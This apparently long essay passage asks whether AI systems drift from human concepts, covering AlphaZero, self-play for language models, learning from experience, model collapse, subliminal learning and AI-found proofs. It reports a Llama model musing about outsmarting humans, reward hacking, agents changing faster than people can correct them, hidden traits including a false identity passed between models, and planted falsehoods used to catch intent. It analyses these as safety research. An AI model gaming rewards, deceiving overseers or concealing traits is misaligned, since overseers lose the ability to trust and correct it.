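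They also counted the independent directions, or rank, in AlphaZero's activity on 17,184 positions from its own games and 17,184 from human games. At layer 19, the last shared layer before the network splits into its two outputs, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The raw boards had nearly equal ranks, 728 and 730, so they don't explain the difference. The extra 5% suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games do not. It doesn't mean that AlphaZero has 412 concepts that people lack, because a concept need not correspond to one independent direction. Both ranks also describe AlphaZero's activity, so neither measures which concepts a grandmaster has.

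The LessWrong post *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects this approach to the problem of the diamond in the vault, where people can't supply the labels either. It mentions the researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should keep working on superhuman systems, which would help in typical cases, if not in the worst one. Even after a method finds a direction, people still have to learn what that direction means.

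### A queen sacrifice

One of the concepts shows how hard that second half is. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop to g5, where it provokes Black into driving it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, so White has taken two moves to get there instead of one, but Black's pawn is now on h6.

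Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but a few moves later White does something much less familiar and gives up the queen (nine points by the usual count) for a knight and a bishop (six points together). White gets no quick checkmate in return and goes on developing pieces. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, but White would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square.

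A player who knows the usual piece values, the risk to an exposed king and how to provoke a pawn move can follow every step of this plan. AlphaZero is unusual in how much weight it gives each of these and when it applies them. Schut and colleagues suggest that it gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In another puzzle, most players would press their attack on the black king, while AlphaZero brings its queen back and regroups on the far side.

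It is debatable whether this counts as a new concept or a better use of old ones. The researchers say it is not immediately clear what the queen-sacrifice examples have in common from AlphaZero's perspective, and that their descriptions may not fully capture the concept. If the vector contains something more, AlphaZero would have added a concept to the human ones; otherwise, it shares our concepts but weighs them differently. Such a difference could be serious for a value even if the concept translated perfectly, because an agent could understand consent exactly as we do and give it very little weight.

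### What the grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
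| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the last player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. They called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one described a move as "not natural".

These results are encouraging, but the experiment was small and had no control group of grandmasters. The researchers compared the concept's examples with random ones from AlphaZero's games when they taught the concepts to a network, but not when they taught people. The grandmasters may therefore have improved partly because they learned that AlphaZero's solutions tend to be quiet and counterintuitive, and looked harder for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this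 experienced would be less affected. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

The published standard error also looks somewhat too small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Treating each concept as one observation gives a standard error of about 0.32, even if the gains and losses were spread as evenly as whole puzzles allow. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still good evidence of some improvement but much weaker than the published figures imply.

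An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster could fail a puzzle by finding an equally good alternative, or pass by choosing AlphaZero's move for a different reason. The score is therefore only a rough guide to shared concepts, though a reasonable one to playing strength. The players' comments show that they understood at least some of AlphaZero's plans.

The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100. The 97.6% depends on which early version of AlphaZero served as the student, so it doesn't measure the share that people can't learn. The researchers chose the concepts they gave to grandmasters partly because the student network had already learned them from examples, and they considered only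 concepts that a sparse vector can represent. To estimate the unteachable share, they would have to try teaching people a random sample of the useful concepts, including those that the student network failed to learn.

### Self-play for language models

Developers have adapted self-play to language models. Unlike AlphaZero, three such systems from 2025, Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPIRAL, start from models that have already learned from human text. The "zero" in two of the names means only that people supplied no practice problems for the later training.

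In the basic loop, the model proposes a problem, tries several times to solve it, and receives a reward when a check confirms the answer. The systems differ mainly in the check. In Absolute Zero, the model writes short programs, and an interpreter runs them. The model may have to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. SPIRAL uses simple two-player games, including noughts and crosses and a small form of poker, where the rules decide who won. R-Zero has no outside check. It uses two copies of a model, one to set questions and one to answer them, and treats the most common of several answers as correct.

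All three need problems that the model solves only some of the time. In SPIRAL this takes care of itself, since the opponent improves along with the player. Absolute Zero gives the proposing role a reward of $1-p$ when the success rate $p$ is above zero, and nothing when every attempt fails. R-Zero's main reward for the question-setter is

$$1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The reward is highest when the answering model is evenly split.

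The type of check strongly affects drift. An interpreter applies the meaning that its human designers gave each command, however the model comes to think about it, while a majority vote only compares the model's answers with each other. Suppose a model misreads "at least five" as "more than five" in 45% of its attempts. In 11 independent attempts, the wrong reading wins the vote about 37% of the time, and training then rewards it. Because the question-setter is rewarded most when the model is evenly divided, training also encourages it to write questions like this. The two copies could gradually settle on a meaning that no person shares, as the speaker and listener did in the picture game.

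This is a worst-case argument, and other words in the question may still lead the model to the correct reading. R-Zero's developers found that the voted answers became less accurate as the questions got harder, but accuracy can fall without any change in meaning. To check whether meaning has changed too, researchers could give the trained model and the base model human-written questions that depend on the difference between "at least" and "more than", and compare their answers.

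Direct measurements of drift are scarce, because the main results for all three systems are scores on standard tests. SPIRAL examined what carried over from games to mathematics and found methods such as working through cases and calculating expected values, both of which people use. A Llama model trained with Absolute Zero at one point wrote about designing a task to outsmart less intelligent humans. The passage is a legitimate safety concern, but it is poor evidence of alien concepts, since it is in plain English and such boasts are common in human fiction.

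Findings about ordinary outcome rewards should partly carry over to self-play. On-policy training tends to reach solutions close to the starting model, which favours keeping the concepts it already has. But in most RLVR, people write the problems, so the model must keep understanding human questions to earn its reward. When the model writes the problems too, it can concentrate on ones that people would never ask. DeepSeek's 2026 work, in which a model constructs its own practice tasks, shows that this is no longer confined to small experiments. That model also learned from a great deal of human text, so it is a very different test from AlphaZero, which learned without human games. The closest equivalent for language would be Han and colleagues' proposal to begin training with artificial tasks.

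### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI should learn much more from its own experience, as AlphaZero did. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They expect the data from agents' own interactions with the world to far exceed the human data used today. They argue that the best human data is running out, and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know because human data doesn't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

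AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems, started from about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work. It then generated 100 million more, about a thousand times as many, by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton want to replace human judgement of an agent's actions with "grounded rewards", which come from the actions' consequences. An expert might judge a cake recipe by reading it, while a grounded reward would depend on whether somebody who ate the cake enjoyed it. They argue that an agent rewarded according to an expert's judgement can never discover a strategy the expert underrates. They also want agents to learn continuously over months or years instead of in short conversations.

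They think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and that a system could find more efficient ones through experience. To show the danger of imitation, they imagine training an AI on human thought from different periods. With ideas from 5,000 years ago, it might explain a physical problem through spirits; from 1,000 years ago, through God; from 300 years ago, through Newton's mechanics; and from 50 years ago, through quantum mechanics. Each change required testing ideas against the world. An AI limited to today's ideas would, in their words, become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

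This is a good reason to expect new concepts, and to expect some theoretical concepts to fall into disuse. It is a much weaker reason to expect experience to replace human concepts in general. People made every change in the example and could explain the new ideas to one another. Physicists who learned quantum mechanics also kept their everyday concepts of chairs and promises. AlphaZero fits the argument only in part. Its search examines far more positions than any person could, which is a very non-human way to think, but its network contains many concepts that chess players already had, so a system can reason in a new way without having a new set of concepts.

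Agents that deal with people also have a reason to keep concepts about people. AlphaZero had only itself to predict, but Silver and Sutton's health assistant would need to predict whether its user will follow advice, and their tutor would need to notice when a student is confused. This kind of experience should make an agent less likely to lose the ability to represent human wants and beliefs, but it gives no similar assurance that the agent will act on them.

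Training from experience has grown since the essay appeared, but nobody has shown that the illegible passages in frontier models' reasoning are a better medium for thought. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

### Replies to Silver and Sutton

Silver and Sutton do have an answer to the worry that grounded rewards will ignore what people want. They suggest that a neural network could choose and combine the signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback would then adjust the combination. If $r_\phi$ is the reward with adjustable settings $\phi$, and $h$ is the user's satisfaction, the plan amounts to

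$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb E_{\pi_\phi}[h],\qquad\text{where}\quad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[r_\phi].$$

The agent learns to maximise the reward, and an outer process adjusts the reward until the user is satisfied. Silver and Sutton say this could correct a bad reward step by step, for example by changing the goal of a paperclip-making AI when people show concern. They add that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

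The researcher Steven Byrnes replies in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this leaves the main difficulty unsolved. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that today's language models mostly avoid a failure that used to worry researchers, in which a system satisfies the letter of its goal but defeats its purpose. He expects such failures to return in systems built mainly on reinforcement learning, because their reward functions "are written in code, not in natural language". A reward function made of heart rates and sales figures contains no words such as "honest", so it can't draw on concepts learned from human text.

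Silver and Sutton intend their outer process to supply the missing meaning through feedback, but $h$ measures only what users report. As with Gao's question about trees, an agent could learn what satisfies people without learning what is good for them. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) agrees that AI should learn from experience, but warns that misleading feedback can change an adaptable reward in the wrong direction. Byrnes also expects severe problems from agents that can keep learning without supervision, since they may change a good deal between rounds of human feedback, before people can correct them.

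One commenter on Byrnes's first reply was more hopeful. Based on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, the commenter thought developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable systems. If so, commercial pressure would produce many of the tools that alignment needs. The commenter was unsure about this, and set aside the possibility that an AI's internal goals differ from its reward.

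Commercial pressure works best on failures that the paying user can see. In the billing example, the user is the company, which rewards its sales agent for profit and sales, both on Silver and Sutton's list of possible grounded signals. As long as revenue rises, the company has little reason to report a problem. The customer with the unexpected bill can tell that the agent no longer takes agreement into account. But that information would reach the outer process only if customer complaints also counted as feedback, and only from customers who noticed the problem.

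## Training on text written by models

Like experience, text written by models is an alternative to human data, and it is already in common use. Its effect on concepts depends on how developers use it. When a model retrains on its own unfiltered output, rare content tends to disappear from what it produces. When a student model learns from a teacher's output, it may pick up traits that no reader could find in the text. When developers keep only the outputs that pass a check, the check largely determines what the model learns.

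### Retraining on unselected output

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "model collapse" to what happens when each generation of a model learns from the previous one's output. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the models produce a narrow range of output that looks little like the original data.

Random sampling is enough to cause this. Start with a normal distribution that has mean 0 and variance 1, and draw 100 numbers from it. Fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. Then draw 100 numbers from the new distribution, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, which sits closer to the sample than the true mean does. The estimate is therefore slightly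 too low on average, by a factor of 99/100:

$$\mathbb E[\sigma_k^2]=0.99^k,\qquad \mathbb E[\sigma_{100}^2]\approx 0.37.$$

At the start, about 1 number in 370 is more than 3 away from zero. If the variance fell to 0.37 and the centre stayed at zero, fewer than one in a million would be. The centre also moves, because each sample's mean is slightly off. After 100 rounds, its expected squared distance from zero is 0.63, so it has typically moved about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. If several companies ran this loop separately, each would probably end up with a narrow distribution in a different place.

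Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks towards zero in practically every run. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up.

Collapse is slow when the samples are large. For a normal distribution, it takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round, according to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024). Words that are more common in the original text are more likely to survive. In one of the paper's models, a word's count in each round is drawn at random from a distribution whose average is the previous count. A word that starts with 1,000 occurrences then has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving 100 rounds, while a word that starts with ten has a chance of between 10% and 26%.

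Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on its predecessor's continuations of those articles. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 20 to 28 on the original test articles. The damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and probably sped up the loss of rare phrasing.

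Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, studied which parts of language disappear first. They ran ten generations of self-training with two 7-billion-parameter models, restarting from the same base model each time so that any damage had to come from the data. Rare forms disappeared before common ones, and irregular verbs became regular. Constructions that depend on context and the speaker's purpose disappeared before purely grammatical ones. They also scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without filtering, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Drawing on research into how human languages evolve, they argue that repeated learning makes a language simpler and that only the need to communicate keeps it expressive.

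This loop is more likely to cause loss than the other three kinds of drift. A moral distinction that few writers make could disappear in the same way as a rare word. The loop does not tend to produce useful new concepts, because nothing in it rewards a better description of the world. It does produce errors, and later generations of OPT-125m wrote text that the original model would never have written. However, these studies measured what the models wrote, not what their networks still represented.

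### Keeping the human data

Training each new model on text from the previous one does much less damage if developers add that text to the old data instead of replacing the old data with it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained successive small language models from scratch on children's stories. Error on unseen stories rose when the researchers replaced the earlier data with each model's output, but stayed the same or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. More data alone does not explain this, because error still rose, though more slowly, when models trained on an equally large collection of purely synthetic stories.

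A simple linear model shows why adding works. Suppose the random error in each new batch contributes $c$ to the squared error of the fit. If batches replace one another, the total after $n$ rounds is $cn$, which grows without limit. If they accumulate, the $i$-th batch is only $1/i$ of the data, so its error moves the fit only $1/i$ as far. The total is then

$$c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<1.65\,c,$$

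however many rounds there are, although the original data becomes an ever smaller share of the whole.

This answers forecasts of total collapse better than it answers the worry about human concepts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in the language experiment, so the experiment shows that a fixed starting collection keeps later models from drifting, whoever wrote it. Rare details can also disappear while average error stays under control. In a test on pictures of faces, a network trained on accumulating data still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories.

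Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. They concluded that the most catastrophic predictions assume unrealistic conditions, such as developers discarding all their earlier data, but that the threat to rare data is real. (Schaeffer also worked on the experiment with children's stories.) A survey passage in *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. That is compatible with the result on accumulation, since error can stop falling without rising.

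The newest work examines effects that average results hide. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version trained further on accumulated synthetic data. The further training strengthened the school mathematics skills the model was already good at and weakened the ones it was bad at. According to *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), earlier studies found that repeated training on generated data harms the representation of minority groups most. Keeping the human data therefore protects common concepts well but rare ones less reliably.

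### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Developers often train a student model on the output of a different model, the teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes Cloud and colleagues' discovery that this can pass on traits that the text doesn't appear to contain, which they called subliminal learning. For example, a teacher that prefers owls continues lists of numbers, and a filter removes everything except the numbers. A student trained on those numbers then becomes more likely to say its favourite animal is the owl. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, subliminal learning mostly failed unless the teacher and student had the same starting model. According to their theory, this is because training one network to imitate another on almost anything makes it more like the other in general if both started from the same weights.

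Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that most of the effect comes down to one direction in the network's activity. Let $h(x)$ be the activity on prompt $x$. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activity by

$$v=\mathbb E\big[h(\text{instruction}+x)-h(\text{neutral}+x)\big].$$

The student learned a direction closely aligned with $v$. Adding the student's direction to the untrained model produced the preference, and undoing the change along that direction removed more than half of the student's preference. A preference for an animal passed to the student only if adding that animal's direction could already change the untrained model's answers. In these cases, then, training gave more influence to a concept the student already had rather than adding a new one.

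Blank and colleagues also added random directions to a teacher, and students learned those too, though with no recognisable effect on behaviour. This result is more troubling for drift because if a teacher had developed a direction for something people have no word for, a student with the same starting model might inherit it from text that looked ordinary. That would be a case of addition, and nobody could detect it by reading the data.

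Later experiments have weakened the condition that the two models share a starting point. Tang and colleagues trained small models on number sequences from teachers that differed from them in various ways. They then counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control model did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
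|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The pattern is similar in larger models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences. A student trained on them from the same starting model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. But using a different starting model does not reliably prevent traits from passing to the student. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was some other model, such as GPT, and removed all the names from its output. A Gemma student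 trained on that output ranked the false identity first in all five cases.

A shared starting point matters even less when students learn from a teacher's probabilities, as in the on-policy distillation that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4. With this method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of the transfer was less hidden than in the number experiments, because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. Leaving these names out of the training signal sharply reduced the transfer.

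Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared when they trained small add-on matrices, a method called LoRA, but disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also generally disappeared if the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect after training the whole of a very small network. It may therefore be weaker in ordinary training than the most striking examples suggest.

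A preference passed between models can last for many generations under favourable conditions. In Vo, Nguyen and colleagues' *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a preference for owls passed through ten generations of student models through numbers alone, with each student starting from the same base model. The original teachers mentioned owls in all their answers, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. These rates are not typical, because the researchers chose two of the three lineages for having teachers that produced plenty of usable numbers. When the researchers removed the standing instructions, the last students stopped mentioning owls, but a probe still found the owl direction in their activity, which behavioural tests alone would have missed.

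Exactly what the student inherits is less clear. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when the teacher likes owls, a student that says "owl" may have learned to like owls or only to mention them more readily. Testing a teacher that dislikes owls would distinguish the two. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that the effect spreads to related traits, so a teacher that prefers emerald may also make a student more likely to name similar colours. This suggests that the transfer depends on the student's existing concepts, which group colours much as people do.

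### Keeping only what passes a check

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They discard wrong answers, broken code and poor prose, and this selection turns the loop into a form of reinforcement learning. Suppose a check accepts output $y$ with probability $a(y)$, and the model retrains until it reproduces the accepted outputs in the right proportions. Each round multiplies the probability of $y$ by $a(y)$ and rescales, so after $k$ rounds

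$$\pi_k(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,a(y)^k=\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\ln a(y)}.$$

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with $\ln a(y)$ as the reward and $1/k$ as the strength of the penalty, so each extra round weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

Even a slight bias in the check can therefore become important. Suppose a model writes practice conversations for the sales agent. In 90% of them, "agreed to buy" means that the customer said yes, and in 10% only that the customer didn't object. A check based mainly on completed sales accepts 80% of the first kind and 90% of the second. After 20 rounds, the conversations that treat silence as agreement make up 54% of the total. A strict right-or-wrong check, like a right-or-wrong reward, favours no correct output over another, so the mix of correct outputs changes only through sampling noise.

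*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion in a simple statistical model. A check accepts data that fit its own estimate of the truth, within some margin. Retraining helps at first, because the check removes noise. In the long run, the retrained model converges on the check's estimate, including any error in it, and a stricter check changes only how fast this happens.

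Selecting synthetic data with a good check can greatly improve training. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a network trained on 10 million unchecked synthetic arithmetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, which had learned from one-fiftieth as many. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. Guo and colleagues compared keeping a random 70% of passages with keeping the 70% that a larger model scored highest on tasks such as answering questions about the text. Only the second method maintained the consistent link between meaning and structure.

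How far model-written text or self-play drifts from human concepts therefore depends on what the output is checked for. Text that has to make sense to a reader with human concepts should stay close to those concepts, but selecting text for sales or test results does not keep it close to them.

When the check is itself a model, its scores may also carry hidden traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), student models learned only from a judge model's scores. The researchers established that a trait transferred in 18 of 46 cases when the judge was a version of the student's own model. They established no transfer from judges built on other models, though they trained few students with the larger of those judges.

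### What developers put into synthetic data

Much synthetic text starts from human text. In rephrasing, a model rewrites web pages or articles to make them clearer or more varied, so people still supply the facts and most of the distinctions. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, lists recent models from MiniMax, Moonshot's Kimi team and NVIDIA among those that rely on some rephrasing. Generated problems depend less on human writing and more on how the answers are checked. The paper also notes that many leading companies build their own synthetic collections but keep them private, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much of each kind a model was trained on.

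PleIAs has published SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens, all of them synthetic and based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Models trained only on SYNTH need no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The 600-million-parameter model came within 5 percentage points of the similar-sized Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on open-ended ones, though it was trained on far less text.

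When the team prompted one large model for questions, it kept producing the same few phrasings, so they trained a separate model to write questions and randomly varied features such as the style and the imagined user. They also wrote the reasoning in a shorthand, with special symbols for logical steps and degrees of certainty. This rewording is deliberate, and the models learn from the start to reason in a notation that people do not normally use, though its inventors can explain every symbol.

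### Control, and concepts at second hand

Synthetic data could make models safer by giving developers more control over what they learn. Nobody knows everything in a web-sized collection of human text. If developers generate the training text instead, they can leave out instructions for weapons and examples of bad behaviour, so the model won't have learned them even if a user gets past its safeguards. They can show the values they want in thousands of situations, test how the model applies them to new ones, and revise the data. They can also add small falsehoods, such as describing a software flaw as still open after engineers have fixed it. If the model tried to exploit the flaw, it would reveal its intentions without doing harm. In the most ambitious version of this view, the model could not adopt bad values because it would have no way to represent them.

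SYNTH supports the modest version. Its developers could choose which facts their models memorised, and about a fifth of the examples teach a model to refuse, hedge or correct the question. But the models did much worse than Qwen on some tests of broad knowledge, which the developers attribute to the limited range of sources. Limiting the sources would presumably weaken a model's understanding of values too. A model that had never read about deceit might be harder to make dishonest, but it would also be worse at noticing that someone was lying to it or that its own summary was misleading. The ambitious version deliberately removes concepts as a safety measure, but it is hard to remove the concept of dishonesty while leaving a precise concept of honesty.

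Developers can also choose the topics of the text without controlling its concepts, because the teacher model generates the wording. If a teacher has started to treat "did not object" as "agreed", it can generate a million fluent conversations that do the same, and a student trained only on those conversations has no human usage in its data to correct this. Subliminal learning raises the possibility that a trait passes to the student even when people check the data carefully.

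People learn most of their concepts from other people, so learning secondhand is not a problem in itself. But people also use those concepts with others, who correct them when they misuse a word. Training on synthetic data lacks this correction unless developers also include human text or have people check the results. Including human text will take more effort as models write more of the web and the scientific literature.

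The experiments on these loops mostly measure writing, test scores and preferences. Blank et al. and Vo et al. looked inside the network, but they examined one direction at a time, usually one representing an animal. Shi et al. compared whole sets of features, but their supervised runs used only a larger model's solutions. Without runs on human-written solutions for comparison, their results can't show how much of the change came from the text being synthetic.

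The SYNTH team has already trained a 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH and another of the same design on English Wikipedia itself. Researchers could help answer this question by giving both models odd-one-out tests, including the one suggested for the sales agent's concept of agreement. SYNTH also contains reasoning and exercises that Wikipedia lacks, so a cleaner experiment would use a plain rewrite of the Wikipedia articles. Testing the model that did the rewriting would then show whether it departs from human judgement in the same ways as the model trained on its text.

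## Whether people can follow AI-made mathematics and science

Models now write part of the scientific literature, and mathematics is the easiest field in which to check whether people can still follow that work. In 2026 AI settled problems that experts had worked on for decades, and some of those experts have publicly described reading the proofs. If the models had relied on concepts that people lack, the experts should have struggled to follow them.

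### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than $n$. By May 2026 an internal OpenAI model had disproved this by finding arrangements with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs, for some fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, gave a shorter version of the proof, followed by comments from each mathematician.

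Erdős's own best arrangement was a square grid. Two grid points are $\sqrt{65}$ apart if the squares of their horizontal and vertical gaps add up to 65. Since $65=1^2+8^2=4^2+7^2$, each point has up to 16 neighbours at that distance, and shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ turns those distances into unit distances. Numbers with more prime factors of the right kind give more neighbours, so Erdős used more primes as the grid grew.

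The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. A number field is a system made by adding roots of equations to the ordinary fractions, and its degree measures how large the extension is. In a suitable sequence of fields, a prime such as 101 splits into more and more factors as the degree grows, and each pair of factors offers another choice. If $f$ is half the degree, the number of elements of length 1 in the simplified proof is at least

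$$\left(\frac{k+1}{r^2}\right)^{f},$$

where $r$ is fixed and the proof can set $k$ as high as it needs. Each element has $f$ complex coordinates, and in these fields an element with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. Keeping a single coordinate therefore gives points in the plane without losing the unit distances. The number of points and the number of unit distances both grow exponentially with $f$, but the second grows faster, which keeps the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

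That amount was only about $6\times10^{-38}$ in the simplified proof. Will Sawin, one of Alon's co-authors, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026).

Most of the ingredients were decades old, including a 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich that supplies the fields. Sawin explains that people had missed the combination because the natural version of this approach gives exactly Erdős's old bound for any single field, so they had no reason to expect that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree, but he found the idea of letting the degree grow "a very scary dynamic".

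The experts understood the proof quickly. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check it, says it did not take long to convince him. Victor Wang notes that the digested version takes a few pages for someone with a semester or two of graduate number theory. Arul Shankar considers the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same group could have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time if anyone had given them a reason to look.

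Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Suppose the shortest hint that lets experts rebuild the proof takes $k$ yes-or-no choices, or bits, and they then need time $t$. The difficulty is roughly $2^k+t$, since without the hint they could try all $2^k$ possibilities. A 10-bit hint would mean about a thousand attempts, and a 30-bit hint about a billion. The measure also roughly indicates how far a proof is from human concepts, because experts can immediately use a hint in familiar terms but would need a long explanation of an idea that has no name.

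Gowers guesses that the hints for this proof would be fairly short. They would include looking for a counterexample, generalising Erdős's grid and, at Sawin's suggestion, letting the degree grow while keeping the primes bounded. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof of a related result would need much longer hints. By this measure, the AI proof was closer to what experts already knew than some human proofs are. However, Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

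### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of $n$ points takes about $n^3$ steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that neither exponent could be lowered, and used this assumption as evidence that many other problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's model Claude.

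Earlier researchers had shown how to reduce both problems to computing a chosen set of entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Fast matrix multiplication applies a small algebraic identity repeatedly, so the work branches like a tree, with the multiplications at the tips. The new idea is to skip every branch that is not needed for any of the chosen entries. This would save little if different entries required different branches, but with an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, each entry has one tip to itself and shares all its others with many entries.

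Suppose the matrices are $N\times D$ and $D\times N$, with $N$ at least $D^{18}$, and the task is to find up to $N^2/\sqrt D$ entries. The simplest version of the algorithm visits about $N^2/D^{1/18}$ tips, which is a small saving over the $N^2$ entries in the full product but enough to disprove both assumptions.

This algorithm also recombined existing ideas, and two experts, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, had come close to it when they tried similar approaches with other identities. Anthropic shared the algorithm with them in September 2026 and their paper appeared on October 5, so they took at most five weeks to understand, simplify and strengthen it. They also added a version that answers queries about single entries as they arrive.

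### The Unique Games Conjecture

The strongest candidate for a new concept is in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot conjectured that, for systems of equations of the form $x_i-x_j=b_{ij}$ modulo a large prime, finding an assignment that satisfies 1% of the equations is NP-hard even if some assignment satisfies 99% of them. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. OpenAI released the proof on October 6, 2026, along with papers on hundreds of other problems.

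Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions on his blog. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her as saying that the paper was so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and that its central construction was "some alien craziness". The construction is a code, which here means a redundant way of writing down an answer that lets a checker catch a wrong one by reading only a few places. It was neither of the two codes she would have expected.

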